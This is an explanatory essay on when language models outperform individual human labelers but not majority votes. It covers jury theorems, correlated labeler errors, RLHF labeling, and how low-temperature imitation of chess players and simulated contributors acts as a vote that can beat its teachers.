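# AI models that outperform individual labelers but not the crowd, and which forms of human oversight then fail

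## One labeler, a crowd and a model: the basic arithmetic

Suppose a website pays people to decide whether comments break its rules. Each person, working alone, judges 70% of comments correctly, and a language model judges 85% correctly. If nine people judge each comment separately and the site goes with the majority, it gets 90% right. The model is then more accurate than any one of the people who are supposed to check it, but less accurate than the majority vote of nine.

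Human oversight of AI means using people's judgments to check a model's outputs or steer its training. It usually rests on the premise that the checker's judgments are more accurate than the model's. On this website, the model is more accurate than any single checker but less accurate than the group, so how well oversight works depends heavily on whether it uses one person's verdict or several.

A *labeler* (many papers say annotator or rater) is a person who judges or labels single items, either to produce training data for a model or to check its output. A *crowd* is a group of labelers whose independent judgments on the same item are combined into one. A *panel* is a crowd of stated size, assembled to evaluate something or to serve as a comparison. *Aggregation* is the rule for combining the judgments, most often a majority vote, sometimes a weighted vote or an average.

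In the *intermediate regime*, as on the website, the model is more accurate than a typical single labeler and less accurate than the crowd. Models below this regime are less accurate than a typical labeler, so a person who replaces the model's answers with their own improves them on balance. Models above it outperform every crowd the overseers could assemble, so pooling more human verdicts no longer produces a judge better than the model.

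How a model compares with a crowd depends on the task, who the labelers are and how many of them vote. Five of the website's labelers voting together reach 83.7%, a little short of the model, and seven reach 87.4%. The model is therefore more accurate than five labelers and less accurate than seven. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, turn this kind of comparison into a measure called rater equivalence. There are real cases like this. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what share of women would find an online comment toxic, and a single model estimate came about as close to the truth as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The study defined the truth as the average rating of at least 50 women, so no model could have beaten the full crowd. This problem recurs in the field because for many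 labeling tasks the vote is the only answer available. The arithmetic below assumes that each item has a right answer independent of the vote.

### Why a crowd beats its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

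With three labelers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%), which makes 78.4%. Now add two more labelers. They can change the outcome only where the first three split two to one, and only if both newcomers vote with the minority:

- On 18.9% of comments just one of the three was right. Both newcomers are right 49% of the time, which rescues 9.3% of all comments.
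- On 44.1% of comments two of the three were right. Both newcomers are wrong 9% of the time, which spoils 4.0%.

The net gain is 5.3 points, which brings the accuracy of five labelers to 83.7%. Two labelers who are each right more than half the time are more likely to both be right than to both be wrong, so each added pair corrects more majority votes than it makes wrong. Seven labelers reach 87.4% and nine reach 90.1%. By the same reasoning, if p is below one half, each added pair makes the majority less accurate, and a large crowd is almost surely wrong.

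When labelers differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best labeler alone. If one labeler is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann review the effects of unequal competence in *Jury Theorems*. Adding ever weaker voters can lower a majority's accuracy towards 50%, and the best rule, if votes are independent, gives more weight to more accurate voters. Under that rule, the good labeler's vote would decide the outcome in the example. With more than two options, voters in a very large crowd can each be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one.

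### Why labelers who never meet still err together

The independence assumption fails even when labelers work alone at their own screens, because anything that influences several of them at once makes their errors correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions such as noise or heat. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* gives a strict version of the requirement, that Condorcet's independence holds only if the truth is the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors don't meet it because they don't see the crime and rely on the same testimony about it, so if the testimony is misleading, it misleads all of them.

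Labelers are in the same position as the jurors because they all read the same comment, usually without the surrounding conversation, and apply the same written guidelines. If the guidelines handle sarcasm badly, the flaw affects all nine votes on a sarcastic comment.

Votes on one kind of item, with the shared influences held fixed, are close to independent. But Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the theorem's competence assumption, that jurors are right more often than not, can then fail. Their example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Jurors are mostly wrong in cases like that one, so by Condorcet's theorem a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann can prove a more modest result from weaker premises. If jurors' accuracy on a problem is 70% at least as often as it is 30%, and likewise for every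 other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 50%, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off short of certainty.

### Counting correlated labelers

The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate for judgments on a numerical scale. Let V be the variance of one labeler's judgment, the average squared distance between that judgment and its long-run mean. Let c be the correlation between the errors of two labelers. It is 0 if one labeler's error carries no information about the other's, and 1 if they always err identically.

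The sum of k judgments has a variance made up of k terms of size V, one per labeler, and k(k − 1) terms of size cV, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

cV + (1 − c)V/k

The second part shrinks as labelers join. The first part does not contain k at all, and no amount of hiring touches it. Independent labelers would have left a variance of V divided by their number, so dividing V by the expression above gives the number of independent labelers that the k correlated ones are worth:

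k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.3, three labelers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten to 2.7, and a hundred to about 3.3. Adding more labelers barely increases this number, because it can never exceed 1/c, which is about 3.33.

Statisticians have known about these ceilings since at least 1985, when Clemen and Winkler remarked in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* how low they tend to be. The same ceilings appear in recent work on groups of AI models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the 1/c ceiling for AI judges that vote on labels. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand whose members' votes correlate at only 0.1 is worth about ten independent voters.

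Amin and colleagues add a further term, the squared bias. If labelers on average rate every comment too leniently, their average rating will be too lenient by the same amount no matter how many labelers there are. Bias and the cV term are both *systematic error*, which many labelers share and which adding more labelers therefore cannot remove. Bias stays the same from one repetition to the next, while the shared error behind cV varies.

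### The effective number does not give the accuracy of a majority

A crowd "worth 2.7 labelers" is only sometimes about as accurate as a majority of three, because the effective number measures the variability of the average, or of the share of votes for the right answer, rather than how often the majority is right. According to a theorem in *Odds Law*, as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which the typical member is more likely wrong than right. Correlated errors therefore only slow the crowd's improvement if they come from items that are hard for everybody, but they keep its error rate from falling to zero if they come from items that fool everybody.

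The table shows this for labelers who are right 70% of the time overall. The last two rows have almost the same correlation between errors, 0.18 and 0.19.

| How the labelers err | 1 labeler | 9 labelers | 101 labelers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, right 70% of the time on every comment | 70% | 90.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Many comments are hard: right 55% of the time on five eighths of them, 95% on the rest | 70% | 76.3% | about 90% | 100% |
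| Some comments mislead: right 80% of the time on four fifths of them, 30% on the rest | 70% | 80.4% | 80.0% | 80% |

Compare the website's model, at 85%. In the first row nine labelers beat it. In the second row nine do not, though 101 do. In the third row no crowd does, and the same model with the same score has left the intermediate regime at the top. (The small drop from nine labelers to 101 in that row is no slip. A panel of nine still stumbles on the right answer to about one misleading comment in ten, and a panel of 101 practically never does.)

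Real items do not sort themselves into two piles, so a smoother version is useful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats each vote as the result of a shared influence and a private one, both following a bell curve, and derives the error that a majority keeps however many voters join:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the underlying influences, which is larger than the correlation c between the resulting mistakes. For labelers at 70%, c = 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.48, and the formula then gives an unlimited crowd an accuracy of just under 78%. That is close to the accuracy of three independent labelers, so the loose reading of the effective number is about right here, but it is well below the model's 85%. By this formula, an unlimited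 crowd of 70% labelers outperforms an 85% model only if the correlation between their errors is below roughly 0.15.

The size of c therefore matters a lot, but good measurements for people are scarce. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used three datasets of short reasoning questions about text, each with 100 human labels per item, and estimated that ten human labels carry the information of 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. By the formula above, c is then between about 0.08 and 0.16, around the threshold just mentioned, though the match is loose because the labelers there were not all 70% accurate. The estimate probably overstates how independent people's labels are. Kohli drew the ten labels from each item's pooled answers, without following individuals, and counted a label as correct when it matched the majority of the 100. An error that most of the 100 shared therefore counted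 as the right answer, and such errors produce the third row of the table.

Panels of AI models do worse on the same test. On the main dataset, nine models from seven developers were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had voted independently.

### Where the model's accuracy comes from, and who checks it

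A language model gets most of its knowledge by imitation. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text that people wrote for other purposes. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to mimic them, as *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes it.

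After that, labelers compare answers instead of writing them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a labeler sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is the standard link between scores and choices. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), and training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. At this stage the reward model replaces the labelers, including on requests that no labeler saw.

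*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model of the kind. The paper is old, but few later accounts are as open about the people involved. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked between four and nine model answers per request, and carried out the main evaluations. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, which no doubt made the labels more consistent but is also a textbook common cause of shared errors. Because of cost, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so for most items there was no crowd verdict and the reward model had to learn from a single judgment.

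The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider this quite high for such a complex task, but the figure is hard to interpret. If every comparison had a correct answer, two independent labelers who were each right about 84% of the time would agree that often. So would two labelers who were each right only 70% of the time and whose errors correlated at 0.35. Agreement rates alone don't distinguish a good crowd from a mediocre one with shared blind spots, even though the good crowd's combined judgment could be much more accurate.

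Writers and labelers still have separate roles in training current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training material as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Separately, it describes crowd workers who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior.

Many people wrote the training text, and on most subjects some of them are experts. Far fewer people label and check, and companies hire them more often for general ability than for knowledge of a subject such as drug interactions. On a question about drug interactions, a model could plausibly do worse than a panel of pharmacologists, some of whose writing it learned from, and still do better than any panel its developer has on contract. It would then be in the intermediate regime relative to the pharmacologists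 but above it relative to the hired labelers. The model's accuracy comes mostly from the writers, but whether oversight works depends on the people who do the checking. If the website in the opening case replaced its labelers with specialists who were each right 90% of the time, the same model would fall below the intermediate regime.

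## How imitation removes the errors of individual contributors

A model that learns to predict what people write scores better in training the more closely it matches them, mistakes included. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a model can still be more accurate than every person it imitates. This depends on how the software picks a response from the probabilities the model has learned. If it gives each response as often as people gave it, the model is only as accurate as its average contributor. Always giving the most common response amounts to taking a vote among the contributors, which can be more accurate than any one of them.

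### Imitation without a vote

Zhang and colleagues start with k contributors, f₁ to fₖ, whom they call experts however weak they are. For an input x, such as a chess position, fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that contributor i responds with y. Each input goes to a contributor picked at random, all equally likely, so the training data follow the mixture of the contributors:

f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

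A reward function r(x, y) scores every response. It could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or in chess the chance of winning after the move. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test inputs, so with scores of 1 and 0 it is simply accuracy. *Transcendence* means that the model earns more than the best contributor:

R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

This is a higher bar than the lower edge of the intermediate regime, where the model only has to beat a typical labeler.

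Training minimizes cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the responses in the data. It is lowest when those probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything, so their model learns the mixture f̄ exactly. Their Proposition 1 is that this model, used as it is, never transcends. Drawing a response from the mixture amounts to passing the question to a random contributor, so

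R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

and an average can't be higher than its largest term. Three labelers who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time yield a model that is right 70% of the time.

The proof assumes that every contributor is equally likely to respond to every input. In practice, people write more about what they know, so a model can outperform all its contributors even without a vote. The next section covers this effect, called *expert selection*.

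### How a low temperature becomes a vote

Software that generates text from a model has a setting called *temperature*, T. The usual rule, as *Power-SMC* (2026) gives it, is to raise the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a certain chess position comes up many times in the training games. In 40% of them the player chose the best move, and three worse moves got 20% each. A model that has learned these frequencies then plays as follows:

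| Temperature | Best move | Each of the three others |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 20% |
| T = 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| T = 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| T approaches 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.5, the rule squares each probability, so 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each of the three 0.2s becomes 0.04. The squares add up to 0.28, and 0.16 is 57% of that total.

Polling random players in pairs and ignoring the pairs who disagree gives the same numbers. The two players agree on the best move 16% of the time and on a worse move 12% of the time, so the best move makes up 57% of the agreed answers. T = 0.25 corresponds to four players who all agree. Lower temperatures correspond to agreement among more players, and as T approaches zero, the model plays the most common move in the data. This is a *plurality vote*, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority.

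According to Proposition 2, the model transcends at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, the plurality vote is better than the best contributor. (Zhang and colleagues prove this for a slightly different temperature formula, under which the best move in the example would get 29% at T = 1. Both formulas have the same limit as T approaches 0, and the proof uses only the limit.)

Whether the vote is better than the best contributor depends on the kind of errors people make. If the three labelers make new errors each time, so that a labeler who sees the same comment twice may judge it differently, then in a large dataset the right answer gets 70% of the judgments on every comment, and a model at a temperature near 0 is always right. If each labeler instead has a fixed opinion of every comment, independent of the others' opinions, more data only repeats those opinions. The vote is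 then the same as the three-labeler majority in the previous section, which is right 79.2% of the time. The model beats the average labeler but not the best one, so it does not transcend.

Proposition 3 covers the purest case of fresh errors, in which a single contributor responds at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best response. As long as ρ is below 1, the best response remains the most common one, so a model that imitates this person transcends at a low enough temperature. The frequencies in the table could come from such a player. With four moves and ρ = 0.8, the player chooses the best move 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, so the low-temperature imitation always chooses the best move.

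Errors can also cancel between people. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two contributors who are usually wrong, but in different ways. Suppose two players each find the right move 45% of the time, but one otherwise makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. A low-temperature model of either player alone would blunder every time. When their moves are mixed equally, the right move makes up 45% of moves and each blunder 27.5%, so a low-temperature model of both players would always choose the right move.

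Proposition 4 extends this to specialists who each know one topic perfectly and guess on all others. With ten specialists, ten equally common topics and four possible answers, each specialist is right 32.5% of the time, because they always answer correctly on their own topic and guess correctly on a quarter of the other questions. On any one question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the mixture of their answers puts 32.5% on the right answer and 22.5% on each wrong one. A vote that picks the most likely answer in the mixture is right every time because the nine guess evenly. It would fail if they all leaned towards the same wrong answer.

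The common name for all of this is *denoising*, the removal of contributors' individual errors because those errors differ and the correct answer recurs.

### The vote is also the ceiling

Low-temperature sampling is a plurality vote, so denoising alone can bring a model only up to the crowd's vote. When the most common answer is right, a model at T = 1 is as accurate as its average contributor, and lowering the temperature moves its accuracy towards that of the crowd's vote. The intermediate regime lies between these two levels of accuracy. Real models also fall short of the vote because their data are limited and they learn the frequencies of answers imperfectly.

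The crowd here is the whole population of contributors. A model that has learned from a million people can easily give more accurate low-temperature answers than a vote of nine of them, for the same reason that a vote of a hundred independent labelers is more accurate than a vote of nine.

A model can average out labelers' errors even when each question has been answered only once. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from data in which every correctly labeled example came with 100 randomly labeled ones. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. The best network still classified more than 90% of clean test images correctly. Rolnick and colleagues also compared putting the random labels on repeated copies of the same images with putting them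 on other images. This made almost no difference, so the network was evidently pooling labels across images that look alike.

A model can therefore be more accurate than the vote of the two or three people who labeled an item. Its maximum accuracy is closer to that of the answer a very large crowd of similar people would give. Learning from noisier labels requires more data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

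For longer answers, the vote is only approximate. A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. The difference can make a wrong answer win. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, as before, but all three wrong answers begin with the same word and the right one begins with another. The shared word has a 60% probability of coming first, so at a temperature near 0 the model always starts with it and gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer is twice as probable as any other.

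*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a milder example with two-token answers. One opening leads to a single very likely answer, and the other leads to two less likely ones. Sampling token by token at a temperature of 0.5 leaves 31% of the probability on the second opening, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers leaves 21%. Token-by-token sampling is an exact vote only when the answer is a single token, such as a yes or no on a comment.

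### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where every player has a rating. They used human games played from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site that recorded about a billion games in that time. They trained models with 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named each model after its rating cap, such as ChessFormer 1000. The training data gave each game as a string of characters with the moves and the result, but did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

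To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three reduced levels whose Lichess ratings they had measured. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put ChessFormer 1000 about 500 points above the strongest players in its training data, a gap at which the stronger side normally scores around 95%. Both models exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

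Most of the improvement comes from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For every move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions but exceeded five points in a few.

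Their explanation is that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder decides the game. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders but leaves the ordinary moves about as weak as they were. Even at the low temperature, the model played Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The theory does not fit chess perfectly. It assumes that every contributor could respond to every input, but after about move 15 nearly every position is new, and at most one player in the data faced it. With no votes to count, the model has to pool moves from similar positions, as the digit network pooled labels from similar images. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since its internal representations place positions with similar winning chances near each other.

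### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. If so, stronger players would make fewer individual errors for a vote to remove.

To check this, they sampled a million games from each dataset, took the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and measured how widely the moves were spread. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. It was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, which fits the explanation. But there are only three datasets, and positions that common are mostly openings and endgames. The measure also rises when players split between equally good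 openings, and it does not show whether players' errors are independent.

Later matches suggest that small size isn't what kept all three models near 1500. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a larger model on games between players rated at least 1800 and had it play other imitation models, with every model always choosing its most probable legal move. It beat ChessFormer 1500 by 163 wins to 7 with 30 draws, an advantage of 363 rating points. Its advantage was only 166 points against Chess-GPT, an older model with the same number of parameters and the same kind of input as ChessFormer. ChessFormer 1500 is therefore roughly 200 points weaker than a model of its own size, most likely because of its training data, though the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

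Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier in Maia, a family of models built to predict human chess moves rather than to win. The project trained nine versions for rating levels from 1100 to 1900, each on games by players near its level. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compared a game against Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100 a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, almost 400 points above its training level.

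Maia's gain also shrinks as the players it imitates get stronger. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, Lichess user jk_182 ran three versions on 20,552 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. The versions trained on games by players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435. These levels mean little in themselves, because puzzle ratings are not game ratings and puzzles require looking ahead, which these models did not do. The closeness of the three results is more informative. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the original study of Maia, found that any two versions chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions.

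One reading is that weak and strong amateurs often have the same favorite move in a position, but the weak ones depart from it more often. A vote would then help the weak players a lot and the strong ones little, much as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the most recent version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly. (Their Chessformer is unrelated to the ChessFormer models.) A predictor that names one move per position can be right only as often as players choose that move, so among players of similar strength the favorite move must get at least 57% of the votes on average. These votes therefore often have a clear winner.

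### A hundred contributors who are usually wrong

In chess, nobody controls how many players find a given move or whether their errors are independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built an artificial world in which they controlled both. They took a large network of real facts about people, places and occupations and replaced all the names with invented ones, so that no model could have been trained on text about them. This world had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts.

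They then simulated contributors. For each fact, a contributor had a fixed probability of believing the true version. Otherwise the contributor believed a false version of the same type, such as one with a different country. Different contributors' errors were independent. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million short paragraphs that the contributors wrote about the entities. They then asked the model to complete each fact, such as where a certain person died.

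With 100 contributors who were each right on 20% of the facts, the model was right on more than 80% at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed near 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts. The result at temperature 0 works like a vote with many options. On a typical fact, about 20 contributors give the true answer, and the other 80 are spread over many false ones. If there are 40 plausible false answers, each gets about two votes, so the true answer gets the most.

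The number of contributors mattered a great deal in this test because each one repeated the same false beliefs in every paragraph. A model that imitated only one of them would be right on 20% of the facts at any temperature, however much that contributor wrote. Extra text from one person helps only if the person makes new errors each time, as in Proposition 3. If the errors repeat, improving the model requires text from more people.

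The experiment shows that an ordinary language model can carry out the vote when the errors are independent, as Abreu and colleagues ensured they were. It does not show how often people's errors are independent, and Abreu and colleagues doubt that they usually are. Zhang and colleagues had also found that existing language models scored better on a reading comprehension test when the temperature was lowered. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so their result is evidence of less noise in the answers, not of transcendence.

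### When the most common answer is wrong

If the 40% move in the chess example were a tempting mistake and one of the 20% moves were the best, then by the table above, a model at T = 1 would play the best move 20% of the time. That would fall to 14% at T = 0.5, to 5% at T = 0.25, and towards zero as T approaches zero. On positions like this, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than a randomly chosen contributor.

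Rolnick and colleagues found the same boundary with digits. For every correctly labeled example, they added 20 that were wrongly or randomly labeled, and they increasingly skewed the wrong labels toward one particular digit. Accuracy barely changed until that digit was about as common a label as the correct one, and then it dropped.

Chess players share some mistakes. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the Maia models, players stop making at a rating of around 1500. A low-temperature model trained only on weaker players would make it too. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Many blunders are therefore shared among players, and a vote would not remove them.

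Shared errors can also make the majority vote less accurate than the best contributor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 AI models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A new model that imitated all 15 equally and answered at a temperature near 0 would score about 84%, below its best contributor, so the condition in Proposition 2 would not hold. People's errors are probably less alike than those of AI models, as Kohli's estimates in the previous section suggest, so this example likely overstates the problem for human contributors.

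The overall effect depends on how many questions are of each kind. A fifth of the comments mislead the previous section's labelers. A model of those labelers with all the noise removed would be 80% accurate, the same as an unlimited crowd of them, and would get every misleading comment wrong. More data or a lower temperature would not help. A large vote of the same labelers wouldn't expose the errors, because it would get the same comments wrong.

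Zhang and colleagues also write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Denoising brings out answers that many contributors already give. When most contributors get a question wrong, the few who know the answer need more influence on the model than their numbers alone would give them.

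## How models draw on the contributors who know, and combine what they know

People write more about what they know. Pharmacologists write far more about drug interactions than other people do, so a model that imitates text on drug interactions mostly imitates pharmacologists. This effect is expert selection, and Cunningham (2023) gave an early account of it in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Cunningham notes that a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water, an entomologist on bugs, and an astrologer on astrology. Expert selection can lead a model to the right answer when an equal-weight vote of its contributors would be wrong.

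A model can also combine facts when no single contributor knew all of them. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization*. It is harder to achieve, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

### A lawyer and a cryptographer

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer write all of a model's training text. The test questions are all yes-or-no questions on which the popular answer is wrong. Half are about law (does a contract have to be in writing?) and half are about cryptography (does encrypting a message prove who sent it?). Each expert is right 80% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each is right on 45% of all questions.

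If both teachers write equally often about both fields, 45% of the answers to any question in the data are right and 55% are wrong. A model at temperature 1 is then right 45% of the time, like its teachers. At a temperature near 0, it is always wrong because it gives the most common answer.

If each expert instead writes 80% of the text on their own field, the share of right answers rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. The table shows how the model's accuracy depends on who writes the text.

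| Share of the text on each field that its expert writes | Model at T = 1 | Model as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 55% | 48.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 66% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% |

At T = 1, the model beats both contributors as soon as experts write more than half of the text on their own fields. Proposition 1 in the previous section rules this out only when all contributors respond equally often to every input. Zhang and colleagues noted that unequal weighting might make transcendence possible and left the analysis to later work. The low-temperature vote needs a somewhat larger expert share, switching from always wrong to always right when that share passes 57%.

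### The condition for two contributors

Abreu and colleagues supplied part of that analysis. Call the two contributors a and b. Let g(a|x) be the share of the training data on question x that comes from a, and let r(a|x) be the average score of a's answers to it. By their Theorem 2.1, a model that reproduces the mixture of the two can beat both only if

E[(r(a|x) − r(b|x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

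where E is the average over the test questions. In words, the contributor who writes more on a question must tend to be the one who answers it better, and questions with large gaps count for more.

The proof starts with the mixture's score on each question, g(a|x)r(a|x) + g(b|x)r(b|x). Because the two shares add up to 1, its lead over a is g(b|x)(r(b|x) − r(a|x)), and its lead over b is g(a|x)(r(a|x) − r(b|x)). A model that beats both has a positive average lead over each, and these two averages add up to the expression in the theorem.

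If the lawyer and the cryptographer each write 80% of the text on their own field, the gap in accuracy is 0.7 and the gap in shares is 0.6, so the product is 0.42 in both fields. If they write equal shares, the product is zero, and only a lower temperature could help.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because when one contributor is good at every subject, mixing in the other's answers can lose more accuracy than it gains. For example, a lawyer who also knows cryptography well might be right on 90% of legal questions and 80% of cryptographic ones, while the cryptographer is right on 50% and 90%. If each writes 70% of the text on their own field, the expression comes to 0.10, but the model at T = 1 is right 82.5% of the time, while the lawyer alone is right 85% of the time.

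### Five thousand areas of expertise

To test expert selection, Abreu and colleagues went back to their invented world of 54,500 facts and divided it into 5,000 clusters of connected facts, which served as possible areas of expertise. In one version each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts, and in another 10%. Their accuracy varied from cluster to cluster. A parameter α controlled how strictly they kept to their field. When an expert wrote about an entity, each fact about it went into the paragraph with probability

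αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster. At α = 1, experts never write about clusters in which they know nothing. At α = 0.8, the loosest setting in the experiment, they include 20% of the facts from such clusters and all the facts from clusters they know perfectly.

Each training set had a million paragraphs. Accuracy rose consistently with α, and with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

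The number of experts matters partly because somebody has to know each topic. If each expert knows a random 1% of the clusters, a hundred experts leave about 37% uncovered, and five hundred leave less than 1%.

Abreu and colleagues motivate the experiment with misconceptions that many non-experts share, but they drew each expert's false beliefs separately, which makes the test easier than the problem it represents. With 1% coverage and α = 0.8, the 99 experts who don't know a cluster write about 20 false statements for every true one from the expert who does. A model can still pick out the truth if the false statements are all different, but then much of its success comes from denoising. If the 99 experts had shared one false belief, the model would have learned that belief.

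Proposition 4, on specialists who guess outside their own topic, relies even more heavily on scattered errors, because it assumes that everybody writes equally often about everything. In the earlier case of ten specialists and four possible answers, the vote fails if the nine who are guessing choose one wrong answer 40% of the time and each of the other answers 20% of the time. The right answer then gets 28% of the votes (10% from the specialist and 18% from lucky guesses), and the popular wrong one gets 36%. A modest amount of selection corrects this. If the specialist writes twice as much on the topic as each of the others, the right answer gets about 35% and the popular wrong one about 33%.

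### When the people who write the most are wrong

Selection can also make a model less accurate than its contributors, as the top row of the lawyer's table shows. When experts write only 20% of the text on their own field, the model at T = 1 is right 24% of the time, well below either contributor's 45%. Cunningham expected this for conspiracy theories, partisan issues and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. He also used a simple mathematical model to argue that a computer trained on two people who write down guesses about everything would do worse than each of them on the questions that person knows first-hand.

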